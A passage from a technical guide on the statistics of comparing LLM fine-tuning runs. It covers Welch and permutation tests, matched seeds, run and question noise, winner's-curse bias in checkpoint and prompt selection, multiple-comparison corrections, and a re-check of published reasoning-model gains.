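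The standard deviation of 4.4 points comes from only three runs. If run scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times a three-run estimate, which gives the study's 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those two values, the formula gives 3 and about 400 runs per recipe for the 6.3-point effect, so three pilot runs are almost useless for planning. Five runs narrow the range to 0.60 to 2.9 times the estimate, and ten narrow it to 0.69 to 1.8 times.

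If the low Greek score was an occasional failure, even a well-estimated standard deviation would describe the recipe poorly, and a developer might prefer to compare failure rates. That takes even more runs, about 60 per recipe to distinguish a failure rate of one in three from one in ten at the same 90% power.

### Welch's test and permutation tests

For two sets of unmatched runs, the usual choice is Welch's t-test. It divides the gap between the averages by its standard error, computed from the spread of each recipe's runs:

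$$t = \frac{\bar B-\bar A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}}$$

Unlike the older Student's test, it doesn't assume that the two recipes are equally noisy. The result is compared with a t distribution, whose heavy tails allow for how poorly a few runs pin down the spread. The degrees of freedom are

$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

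With three runs of each recipe, $\nu$ lies between 2 and 4, so the threshold the gap must exceed is between 2.8 and 4.3 standard errors, depending on how unequal the spreads are. The usual threshold of 1.96 applies only to large samples.

*Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of generating synthetic training inputs, its own method DASA and the older GRADMM, with three runs of each. Qwen3-14B scored 81.15 ± 0.29 on MMLU when fine-tuned on DASA's inputs and 80.51 ± 0.16 when fine-tuned on GRADMM's. The gap of 0.64 points works out to 3.3 standard errors with 3.1 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.04. A normal distribution would have given 0.0008. On Qwen3-8B, the gap was 0.68 points and the p-value is 0.006.

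Zhang and colleagues write that three runs are too few to establish significance. Welch's test can find a significant difference with three runs when the gap is large relative to the spread, as it is here, but it assumes that scores are normally distributed, which three runs are too few to check. The reported spreads also call for caution because, for the baseline trained on ordinary text, all six three-run averages match the scores in the paper's main table to the last digit, even though the paper describes those scores as single runs.

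A permutation test avoids the normality assumption. If the two recipes are equivalent, the labels on the runs are interchangeable, so the test reassigns them in every possible way and counts how often the gap between recipes is at least as large as the observed gap. With three runs per recipe, there are 20 possible assignments. Even if every run of the new recipe beats every run of the old one, swapping all the labels gives an equally large gap in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10.

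| Runs per recipe | Smallest permutation p, unmatched | Smallest permutation p, matched seeds | Standard errors needed, unmatched t-test | Standard errors needed, paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The thresholds are for p < 0.05, and those for the unmatched t-test assume equal spreads.

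### Matched seeds

In a matched design, both recipes are trained with the same seeds, and each seed gives one gain, the difference between the two recipes' scores. The paired t-test divides the average gain by $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the gains and $n$ is the number of seeds. The corresponding permutation test flips the signs of the gains in every combination, because if the recipes are equivalent, each gain could as easily have been a loss of the same size.

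Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, used six matched seeds to study the effect of having a language model write the answer key for reinforcement learning. In one task, the trained model had to name a whole number that satisfied a rule. Training with an exact key beat training with the model-written key by 3.0, 1.6, 0.5, 3.2, 0.1 and 3.1 points. All six gains are positive, so the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. A vocabulary task had no exact key, so WordNet, a large but incomplete database of synonyms, supplied both the reference key and the scoring. Training with the reference key beat training with the model-written key by an average of 18.5 points, nearly ten times the average gain on the number task, but the p-value was again 0.031, the smallest possible with six pairs.

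The conclusion about the number task depends on one seed. Its gain was 0.05 points before rounding, well within the evaluation noise of 0.18. If that gain had been slightly negative, the p-value would have been 0.063. The paired t-test, which uses the sizes of the gains, gives a p-value of 0.02, which would hardly have changed.

Matching helps when a seed that is lucky for one recipe is also lucky for the other. The variance of the gains is

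$$\mathrm{Var}(d)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two recipes' scores across seeds. But the paired test has half the degrees of freedom, so it needs a larger gap in standard errors. To give a narrower interval than the unmatched test, the correlation has to exceed about 0.31 with five seeds and 0.58 with three.

A high correlation requires the runs to share random choices. Two recipes that differ only in learning rate can start from the same adapter values and see the same examples in the same order. If the recipes use different datasets or adapter sizes, the same seed leads to different random choices. In reinforcement learning, a shared seed can fix the order of the problems, but the two models soon generate different attempts and so train on different data.

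In *DRIVE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used five matched seeds to test a method that weights training examples so that a model learns mathematics without forgetting other skills. On each of three models, they compared DRIVE with the rival method that had the best average. The score weights GSM8K and tests of general ability equally. The last three columns below are calculated from the published intervals and spreads.

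| Model | Gain (95% interval) | Paired p | Standard deviation of the gains | Expected without matching | Welch's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.68 (0.85 to 2.51) | 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.0002 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.43 (0.46 to 2.42) | 0.015 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.57 (0.77 to 2.37) | 0.006 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.001 |

Matching the runs narrowed the spread on only one of the three models, and Welch's test would have given a smaller p-value on all three. Liu and colleagues were still right to report the paired test, because Welch's test understates the error if the negative correlations on the other two models are real. With five pairs, a sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.063, so the significance of these gains depends on the normality assumption. But the gains are between four and six standard errors and similar on all three models, so chance is an unlikely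 explanation.

The pattern was different in *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compared GRPO with VEPO, a variant that further encourages unusual correct solutions. Over three matched seeds, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 on a 7-billion-parameter model. The standard deviations of these gains were about 0.2 and 0.3. They would have been 0.8 and 0.6 if each method's scores had varied as much but the paired runs had been unrelated. This implies that the two methods' scores on matched seeds had correlations of roughly 0.98 and 0.8.

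It is hard to say whether the seeds caused this, because with only three pairs, unrelated runs reach a correlation of 0.98 about one time in 16 and 0.8 about one time in five. Matching didn't always make the evidence stronger. On the smaller model, the paired test gives p = 0.002 and Welch's test gives 0.009. On the larger model, the paired test gives 0.005 and Welch's test gives 0.003, because the degrees of freedom lost by pairing outweigh the narrower spread. Fu and colleagues claim only that the gain is repeatable, which is a fair reading.

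Training both recipes once with seed 42 gives only one run of each, though the shared seed can make it look like a controlled comparison. Matching seeds can even make an unlucky comparison worse. In Cao and colleagues' three matched seeds, Cue-GRPO had its best pass@1 on the seed where GRPO had its worst. Researchers should choose between the paired and unmatched tests before seeing the scores, because taking the smaller of two p-values produces extra false positives.

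### Runs and questions in one interval

All of these tests treat the benchmark's questions as fixed. A claim that a recipe gives better models on questions of this kind has to allow for both sources of noise. Since every checkpoint normally answers every question, runs and questions are crossed, and a crossed model splits the mark of run $r$ of recipe $a$ on question $i$ into five parts:

$$y_{ari}=\mu_a+U_{ar}+Q_i+W_{ai}+\varepsilon_{ari}$$

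$\mu_a$ is the recipe's average and $U_{ar}$ is the luck of the run. $Q_i$ is how easy the question is for every model, and $W_{ai}$ is how well this recipe suits this question. $\varepsilon_{ari}$ is whatever remains, mainly answer noise. Subtracting one recipe's average from the other's removes $Q_i$. With $R$ runs of each recipe and $N$ questions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar B-\bar A)=\frac{2\sigma_U^2}{R}+\frac{2\sigma_W^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{RN}$$

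More questions don't reduce the first term, and more runs don't reduce the second.

Suppose three runs of a baseline score 58%, 60% and 62% on 2,000 questions, and three runs of a new recipe score 61%, 63% and 65%. The average gain is 3 points. A common mistake is to pool the answers from all the runs and treat them as 6,000 independent answers per recipe. This gives a standard error of 0.9 points and a p-value of 0.0007. But each recipe's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, so the standard error of the gain is √(4/3 + 4/3), or 1.6 points. Welch's test on the run scores gives a p-value of 0.14 and a 95% interval of −1.5 to +7.5 points, so the result is inconclusive.

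Question noise can be added by averaging each question's marks over the three runs of each recipe and taking the difference between the recipes. If these 2,000 differences have a standard deviation of 32 points, their average has a standard error of 0.7. The square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors is 1.8 points. This is slightly too large because both standard errors include answer noise. If $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 0.12, subtracting the last term of the formula once before taking the root reduces the standard error to 1.7 and gives an interval of −1.6 to +7.6.

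Variation between questions adds little to the standard error here because there are so many questions. In this example, the recipe's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points after removing answer noise. On 30 competition problems, that variation alone would contribute a standard error of 2.7 points, regardless of the number of runs.

The same applies to DRIVE, whose intervals account for variation between runs but not between questions. By Wang's rule of thumb, noise from the questions and answers could add a standard error of up to about 0.7 points to its overall score. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B would then be about two standard errors, so it would probably persist on new questions, though this is less certain than the published interval suggests.

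A bootstrap can resample both runs and questions. Each round draws three runs of each recipe and 2,000 questions, all with replacement, and scores every drawn run on the same drawn questions. This needs no formula, but it works poorly with few runs. One time in nine, all three draws for a recipe pick the same run, and on average the simulated run noise has only two thirds of the correct variance. The bootstrap also doesn't account for the uncertainty in that variance. In the example, it would give an interval of roughly −0.1 to +6.1 points, which is much too narrow.

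Mixed-model software can fit the crossed model, but with three runs it may estimate the variance between runs as exactly zero. The result then overstates certainty almost as much as pooling does. With fewer than about ten runs per recipe, it is safer to start from the t interval on the run scores and add the question term.

### Fifteen runs from one project

A project's earlier experiments can sometimes serve as replicates. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained 15 Qwen models while developing their Greek recipe. Six trained only on examples with worked reasoning, while the other nine also went through a second phase that mixed in ordinary conversations without reasoning. A single comparison between the two approaches had shown a difference of 6.3 points, which they considered too small to trust. Across all 15 runs, the reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and the two-phase models 66.7, a difference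 of 6.9 points. The reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings between the two groups.

Fifteen runs can be divided into groups of six and nine in 5,005 ways. The study reports an exact permutation p-value of 0.0008, which corresponds to about four of those divisions. After test questions that overlapped with the training data were removed, the difference was 5.3 points and the p-value was 0.016.

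The calculation assumes that any of the 15 runs could equally well have belonged to either group. But the training corpus changed during the project, and the two groups had different mixes of versions. When the permutation test shuffles labels only among runs on the same version, just 16 arrangements are possible. The actual grouping ranks second, for a p-value of 0.125. The smallest p-value this test could have given is 0.063, so the result isn't evidence against the effect, but better corpora may explain part of it.

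Three of the six reasoning-only runs are the seed replicates of one configuration, but the extra weight this gives that configuration makes little difference, since those three average 73.8 and the other three 73.4. The effect on Qwen therefore looks real, although part of it comes from two-phase models omitting the requested final line. It may not extend to other models, because on GPT-OSS-20B the two-phase model led 68.1 to 62.5, with one run of each.

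Pooling comparisons is harder to defend when they share a possible source of error. Chen and colleagues ran their vocabulary experiment on five models, and every matched pair of runs favoured the WordNet key. They did not combine the models in one test because all five had trained on the same data with the same two keys. If either key was unusual, a pooled test would count its effect five times, as if each model were independent evidence.

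A planned version of the Greek analysis would train both recipes once on each of six corpora. If one recipe won on all six, the sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.031, and the result would apply to a range of corpora instead of one.

### When runs are expensive

The easiest improvement is to score existing checkpoints better. When Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, evaluation noise was about 1 point, and one seed of the number task appeared to favour the model-written key by 0.8 points. Sampling 32 answers and repeating the evaluation three times cut the noise to 0.18 points, and the reversal disappeared. Their estimate of the average gain fell from 2.3 points, with three seeds and the original scoring, to 1.9 with six seeds and better scoring.

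A developer can also run the baseline several times and each new recipe once. If the $n$ baseline runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the new score has to differ from their average by more than

$$t_{n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is the 5% threshold for $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This comes to 5.0 standard deviations with three baseline runs, 3.0 with five and 2.4 with ten.

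The method assumes that the new recipe is as noisy as the baseline, which may be badly wrong. In the DRIVE experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, the standard deviation of the overall score over five runs was 0.08 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.61 for TALR, a rival method. A threshold based on ordinary fine-tuning would be about 0.24 points. A single run of a method as noisy as TALR would cross that threshold about 70% of the time even if there were no true difference.

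Spreading the repeated runs over several recipes makes the noise estimate depend less on any one of them. If a developer runs each of ten recipes twice, the ten pairs give ten degrees of freedom, enough to place the typical standard deviation between 0.70 and 1.8 times its estimate. The threshold for any one comparison still depends on the noise being similar across recipes, but an unusually large gap between two runs of the same recipe is a sign that it may not be.

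Small-scale experiments can also be used to estimate the noise, assuming it doesn't change with model size. The evidence for this is mixed. In the VEPO study, run scores had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and about 0.4 at 7 billion, and DRIVE's were 0.4 to 0.5 on models with 2 to 8 billion. But scores from the GRPO runs described earlier spanned 0.3 points on Qwen3-4B and 10 points on MiniCPM5-2B. A pilot on a smaller model from the same family, with the same data and algorithm, is therefore a better guide than a figure from another paper. It can still miss failures that appear only in longer or larger runs, so a developer who has the compute for a second full-scale run should use it to check the pilot's estimate.

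## Picking the best checkpoint, seed or benchmark

The tests described so far assume that researchers choose checkpoints, seeds and benchmarks before seeing any scores. If they instead keep whichever scores highest, chance alone produces an apparent gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### How a gain appears from nothing

Suppose a training run saves eight checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the base model, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Some scores come out too high and others too low, and the highest of the eight is nearly always one that came out too high. On average, the highest of $k$ equal candidates exceeds the true accuracy by

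$$\text{bias} = c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in one score, $\rho$ is the correlation between the candidates' errors, and $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight independent checkpoints, $c_8$ is 1.42, so the bias is 2.1 points.

Checkpoints from one run usually share some of their noise because they are tested on the same questions. Noise that affects every candidate equally can't change which one scores highest, so it adds no bias, but it remains in that candidate's score as ordinary error.

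| Candidates | $c_k$ | Bias if independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.1 points | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 points | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Error shared across the rewrites made up 40% to 56% of the error variance in their measured gains, which reduces the bias from picking the best one by a quarter to a third.

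If the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When the true differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and independent noise has the same standard deviation, the best of eight candidates is expected to score 3.0 points above the average, and half of that lead is real. Choosing the candidate with the highest score is therefore reasonable, but it is a mistake to report that score as an estimate of how good the model is.

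### Where selection enters

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 training runs, each with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points, but picking the best one brought little benefit on questions that weren't used to pick it. The checkpoint that scored best on half of the test questions beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by only 0.05 on the other half.

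Separate validation questions didn't help much either. In 60 mathematics runs, choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 310 validation examples gained 0.01 points over keeping the final one (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Choosing by validation loss, a common shortcut, lost 0.70 points. For short supervised runs like these, keeping the final checkpoint is a good default that introduces no selection bias. A validation set is more useful in reinforcement learning, where runs can collapse late in training.

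A lucky training run creates a different problem, because its checkpoint may really be good. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) compared 49 versions of a system that detects faked medical scans. The model's weights stay frozen while the system collects advice and small image-analysis tools over 20 rounds, based on its mistakes. The best version scored 87.0% on 200 images, compared with 79.5% for the system without learning. Two repeats with different learning examples scored 76.5% and 74.5%, which brought the three-run average down to 79.3%.

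Even that average is too high, because it includes the run singled out for scoring highest. The two repeats alone average 75.5%, which is below the system that learned nothing. Yet on 2,000 new images the original winner scored 85.4%, against 76.5% without learning. Its advantage was real, but repeating the recipe did not reproduce it.

Tuning only the new method, as in the earlier example with 11 temperatures, inflates its score in the same way. If both methods get the same number of tries, the two biases cancel on average. Tuning also finds settings that really are better, and an untuned baseline doesn't get that improvement.

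*DyJR* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that reuses recent successful answers, shows how large the second effect could be. The paper used pilot runs to choose several of the method's settings, while rival methods kept their own. *DyJR* averaged 34.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, 1.5 points ahead of the closest rival. Doubling the maximum age of its stored answers lowered its score by 1.2 points, and an eightfold increase lowered it by 3.2. Because settings matter this much, equal tuning might have closed the gap. The lead over plain GRPO is more convincing, because the same settings also gained 2.2 points on a smaller model. The paper also selected checkpoints on the test benchmarks, but this didn't give any method a different stopping point, because every method and run in the main comparison peaked at step 240.

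Selection among prompts can produce far larger errors because developers often score them on very few examples. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the model proposed four rewrites of its instructions per round, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 scoring examples, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser. On a question-classification task with 16 validation examples, GEPA's validation score rose by 38.8 points, while accuracy on unused questions rose by 19.2.

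Reporting only the most favourable benchmarks has the same effect. If a recipe does nothing and the measured gain on each of six independent benchmarks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the largest gain will average 1.9 points. The average of the best three will be about 1.1 points.

Leaderboards also have a winner's curse, which matters to developers who use them to choose a base model or a rival to beat. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks, then scored the winners on the other half. The winners' scores on the first half were off by 2.38 points on average, mostly because they were too high. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about 1.7 points on the full benchmarks, and halving it would take four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they estimate that the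 leaders' scores are 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in its top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

### Re-scoring the winner

Scoring the chosen checkpoint on questions that were not used to choose it gives an unbiased estimate of its ability. The luck that helped it win was specific to the old questions and its answers to them, so the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. The baseline needs a score on the same new questions, since they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

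Rerunning the winner on the same questions with new sampling seeds removes only part of the selection bias, because it redraws only the answers. Answer noise and question noise each contribute to the bias in proportion to their share of the variance that the candidates don't have in common. If the two shares are equal, rerunning the best of eight candidates lowers the bias from 2.1 points to about 1.1.

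How much of the selection bias new sampling seeds remove depends on how the models generate answers. When models sample their answers, the scores of closely related checkpoints differ mainly through sampling noise, so new seeds may remove most of the bias. Greedy decoding has no sampling noise, so new seeds remove none of it. Chang and colleagues decoded greedily, so rerunning their selected checkpoints on the same questions would have reproduced nearly the whole 1.33-point gain, even though the gain vanished on other questions.

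Fresh questions remove bias but not noise. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, which eliminated the average error in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. A developer who rejects the winner after seeing its new score and tries the runner-up is selecting on the new questions, so they are no longer fresh.

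When there are few questions, researchers can split them repeatedly, choosing the winner on one part and scoring it on the other, and then average the scores over the splits. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a version called SIREN, whose confidence intervals account for the selection step. The result describes the selection procedure's average performance, which may differ from the performance of a particular winner.

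SIREN also gives better candidates more weight instead of picking a single winner. In the main experiments, the weights differ only slightly. Two candidates that score 70% and 60% would get weights of 52% and 48%, so the reported number is close to the average of the shortlist. A developer who plans to deploy the top candidate would need weights that favour it much more strongly.

### Several benchmarks at once

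Testing one recipe on several benchmarks raises the probability that at least one result is significant by chance. If a recipe has no effect and researchers run a one-sided test for improvement at the 5% level on each of six independent benchmarks, the probability of at least one false gain is $1-0.95^6$, or 26%. With two-sided tests, 26% is the probability of at least one false gain or loss, and the probability of at least one false gain is 14%.

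The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with six tests a p-value must be below 0.0083 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the benchmarks are correlated. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

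The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. For six tests and a target rate of 5%, it compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05 \times i/6$, finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence.

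| Benchmark | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0083, pass | 0.0083, pass | 0.0083, pass |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0100, pass | 0.0167, pass |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0125, fail | 0.0250, pass |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.0333, pass |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0250, fail | 0.0417, fail |
| F | 0.400 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0500, fail | 0.0500, fail |

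Without a correction, five of these results would count as significant. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Holm never accepts fewer results than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice for a paper that claims gains on named benchmarks. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through dozens of recipes for a few to test further, where some false leads are acceptable.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small gains harder to detect. To keep 80% power under Bonferroni, each of six benchmarks needs about 1.5 times as many questions. The 40 comparisons in Kotawala's leaderboard analysis need 2.11 times as many, and the number of unresolved comparisons rises from 11 to 14.

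If the claim is that a recipe improves mathematics in general, testing one average over all the benchmarks, chosen in advance, is usually better than testing each benchmark separately. It requires only one test, so no correction is needed, and it combines gains too small to detect on any single benchmark. Suppose the true gain is 1.5 standard errors on each of six equally noisy, independent benchmarks. Bonferroni-corrected tests would detect at least one gain 56% of the time, while a test of the average would detect a gain 96% of the time. The average is worse when only one benchmark improves. If the gain is four standard errors on that benchmark and zero on the others, the corrected test on that benchmark would detect it 91% of the time, and the test of the average 37%.

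Choosing the average in advance also means fixing the list of benchmarks and their weights. A researcher who drops two disappointing benchmarks out of six before averaging is again selecting based on results, and no correction applied only to the remaining four can account for that.

### When the benchmark steers the search

Automated systems can make thousands of choices using one benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of false improvements in such systems: picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and basing new candidates on earlier results, which gradually adapts them to that particular set of questions. Ordinary corrections don't cover the third source because they assume that the candidates don't depend on the test data.

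Sun and colleagues had a language model improve a program that classifies forest types from map data. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, and an acceptance rule determined whether to adopt one. Every round used the same 2,000 test examples. The researchers used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether each adopted change was a real improvement. They ran the experiment 30 times with each rule.

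| Acceptance rule | Changes adopted per run | False improvements in 30 runs | Final real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Keep a population of top scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| McNemar's test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE, their own rule, tells the proposing model only which change it adopted, if any, and never the scores. The test set can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions. REUSE counts every sequence that could have occurred and divides the 5% error budget among them. In round $t$, after $p$ adopted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets

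$$\delta = \frac{0.05}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

REUSE's allowance is 0.0016 in the first round, about 50 times the Bonferroni allowance of 0.00003, but it soon becomes far smaller. REUSE probably gained so much more than Bonferroni because it used most of its budget early, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 test examples, the difference between the two rules shrank to 0.3 points.

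Taking the highest score led to a final system as good as the one from REUSE, despite 75 false improvements. It mostly harmed the record of progress, in which nearly a fifth of the steps were not improvements. Hu and Tang found that stricter acceptance rules did not produce better final systems overall, and on one task using McNemar's test lost 7 to 12 points of real gain. Taking the highest score may therefore be fine for finding a good model, provided the reported score comes from an untouched test set.

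### Stopping an evaluation early

A developer may also watch the results come in and stop as soon as the gain looks significant. Each look is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. If two models are equally good and the developer tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the questions, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%. With unlimited looks, it approaches 100%. A developer who fixes the number of looks in advance can correct for this with a somewhat stricter threshold. For example, five equally spaced tests at the 1.6% level keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

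Adding training seeds until a result becomes significant causes the same problem. Hu and Tang added four seeds to one experiment after seeing inconclusive results from the first four. The combined p-values were 0.010 and 0.033, but Hu and Tang labelled these values exploratory because their decision to add seeds had depended on the earlier results.

Anytime-valid tests allow unlimited looks. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes one based on betting. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. It starts with a wealth of 1 and on each of these questions bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its wealth that the new model is the one that answered correctly:

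$$E \leftarrow E\,(1+\lambda) \text{ after a gain}, \qquad E \leftarrow E\,(1-\lambda) \text{ after a loss}$$

If the models are equally good, each bet is fair and the average wealth stays at 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the developer can stop when it does and still have a test at the 5% level. With $\lambda = 0.5$, eight gains in a row are enough to reach 20.

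In ZayxShawn's experiments, a model's instructions contained one harmful line that a proposed edit could remove. Keeping every edit that raised the score led to 30% to 42% false improvements. The betting test accepted only the useful edit, with about 18% fewer evaluations. A fixed-size paired test was just as accurate, so the advantage of the betting test was that it could stop early. The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, and Hu and Tang point out that it fails if the developer first picks the best of several candidates on the same questions.

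Bets of half the wealth are also too large for the small gains typical of fine-tuning. At that size, wealth grows only if the new model wins more than 63% of the disagreements. In the 500-question example, with 67 gains and 52 losses, the wealth would end near 0.0001. Even the best fixed bet in hindsight, 13% of the wealth, would bring it to only 2.6. Some tests average over many bet sizes instead of choosing one. Kotawala used such a test on MMLU-Pro and found that it needed 2.15 times as many questions to resolve a given gap as a test with the number of questions fixed in advance. A large gain can still end the evaluation early, but for a gain of two or three points, fixing the number in advance usually takes fewer questions.

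## How many reported gains survive re-testing

Since 2025, several teams have re-tested fine-tuning gains that they or others had reported. Some gains vanished, some shrank because the original baseline was too low, and some held up. The teams used very different standards for deciding whether a gain held up, so each count depends on the standard used.

### Nine models from one starting point

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published reasoning models on six mathematics benchmarks, using one evaluation framework, one type of GPU and decoding settings tuned for each model. They ran every model ten times on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23, and three times on the larger MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Nine of the models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B further trained with reinforcement learning. They concluded that most of these nine were no better than the original model,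 and that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

The published averages and standard deviations make it possible to check these verdicts. With ten runs of each model, the gain in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{\bar B - \bar A}{\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/10}}$$

For DeepScaleR on AIME'24, this is (37.0 − 28.7) / 2.6, or 3.2. A value above about 2.1 is significant at the 5% level.

| Model | AIME'24 gain | Standard errors | AIME'25 gain | Standard errors | Published verdict |
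|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | −4.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | No improvement |
| L1-Max | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.6 | No improvement |
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | Not significant |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.2 | Not significant |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +2.4 | 0.9 | Not significant |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | 1.4 | +1.7 | 0.8 | Modest, overfitted |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 2.6 | +1.7 | 0.7 | Not significant |
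| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 3.7 | +4.7 | 2.3 | Modest, overfitted |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 3.2 | +8.0 | 3.7 | Robust, significant |

The L1 developers mainly wanted to shorten the model's answers, so the lack of an accuracy gain is unsurprising. The calculation matches the verdicts on DeepScaleR and the three Open-RS models, but not those on STILL-3 or FastCuRL.

STILL-3's gain on AIME'24 has a p-value of about 0.02, which would be significant in a single test but is not significant after Holm's correction for nine comparisons. STILL-3 also shows little sign of a gain on AIME'25, so calling the AIME'24 gain unproven is reasonable.

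FastCuRL's AIME'24 gain remains significant after Holm's correction, and its AIME'25 gain is significant before correction. Across all six benchmarks it averages 52.9%, compared with 53.0% for DeepScaleR and 48.4% for the starting model. A separate comparison in the same paper puts DeepScaleR's AIME'25 gain at 4.4 points, about the same as FastCuRL's, instead of 8.0. The data therefore support robust gains for both FastCuRL and DeepScaleR.

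The evidence that FastCuRL and II-Thought overfit is also weak. Their gains were larger on AIME'24 than on AIME'25, but only by 2.9 and 1.6 points, which is one standard error or less. A significant result on one test and a non-significant result on another don't show that the two results differ.

The paper's opening chart goes further and places all the improvements within the starting model's normal variation, but it compares averages of ten runs with the spread of single runs. DeepScaleR's average is only 1.7 standard deviations above the starting model's, but a gap between two averages should be measured in standard errors of their difference, and this gap is 3.2 standard errors.

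### What these scores leave out

The standard errors in the table include only answer noise, so they apply only to these particular AIME problems. If a model's gain varied between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of 30 problems would contribute another 2.7 points of error. DeepScaleR's lead on AIME'24 would then drop from 3.2 standard errors to 2.2, and STILL-3's from 2.6 to 1.7. With the two years combined, giving 60 problems, the leads would be 3.2 standard errors for DeepScaleR, 2.6 for FastCuRL and 1.5 for STILL-3.

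The comparison also leaves out training-run noise, because each recipe is represented by one published checkpoint, which its developers may have picked because it did well on AIME'24. All nine gains are measured against the same baseline, whose ten-run average of 28.7% has a standard error of 1.5 points. If those runs scored low by chance, all nine gains look larger than they are.

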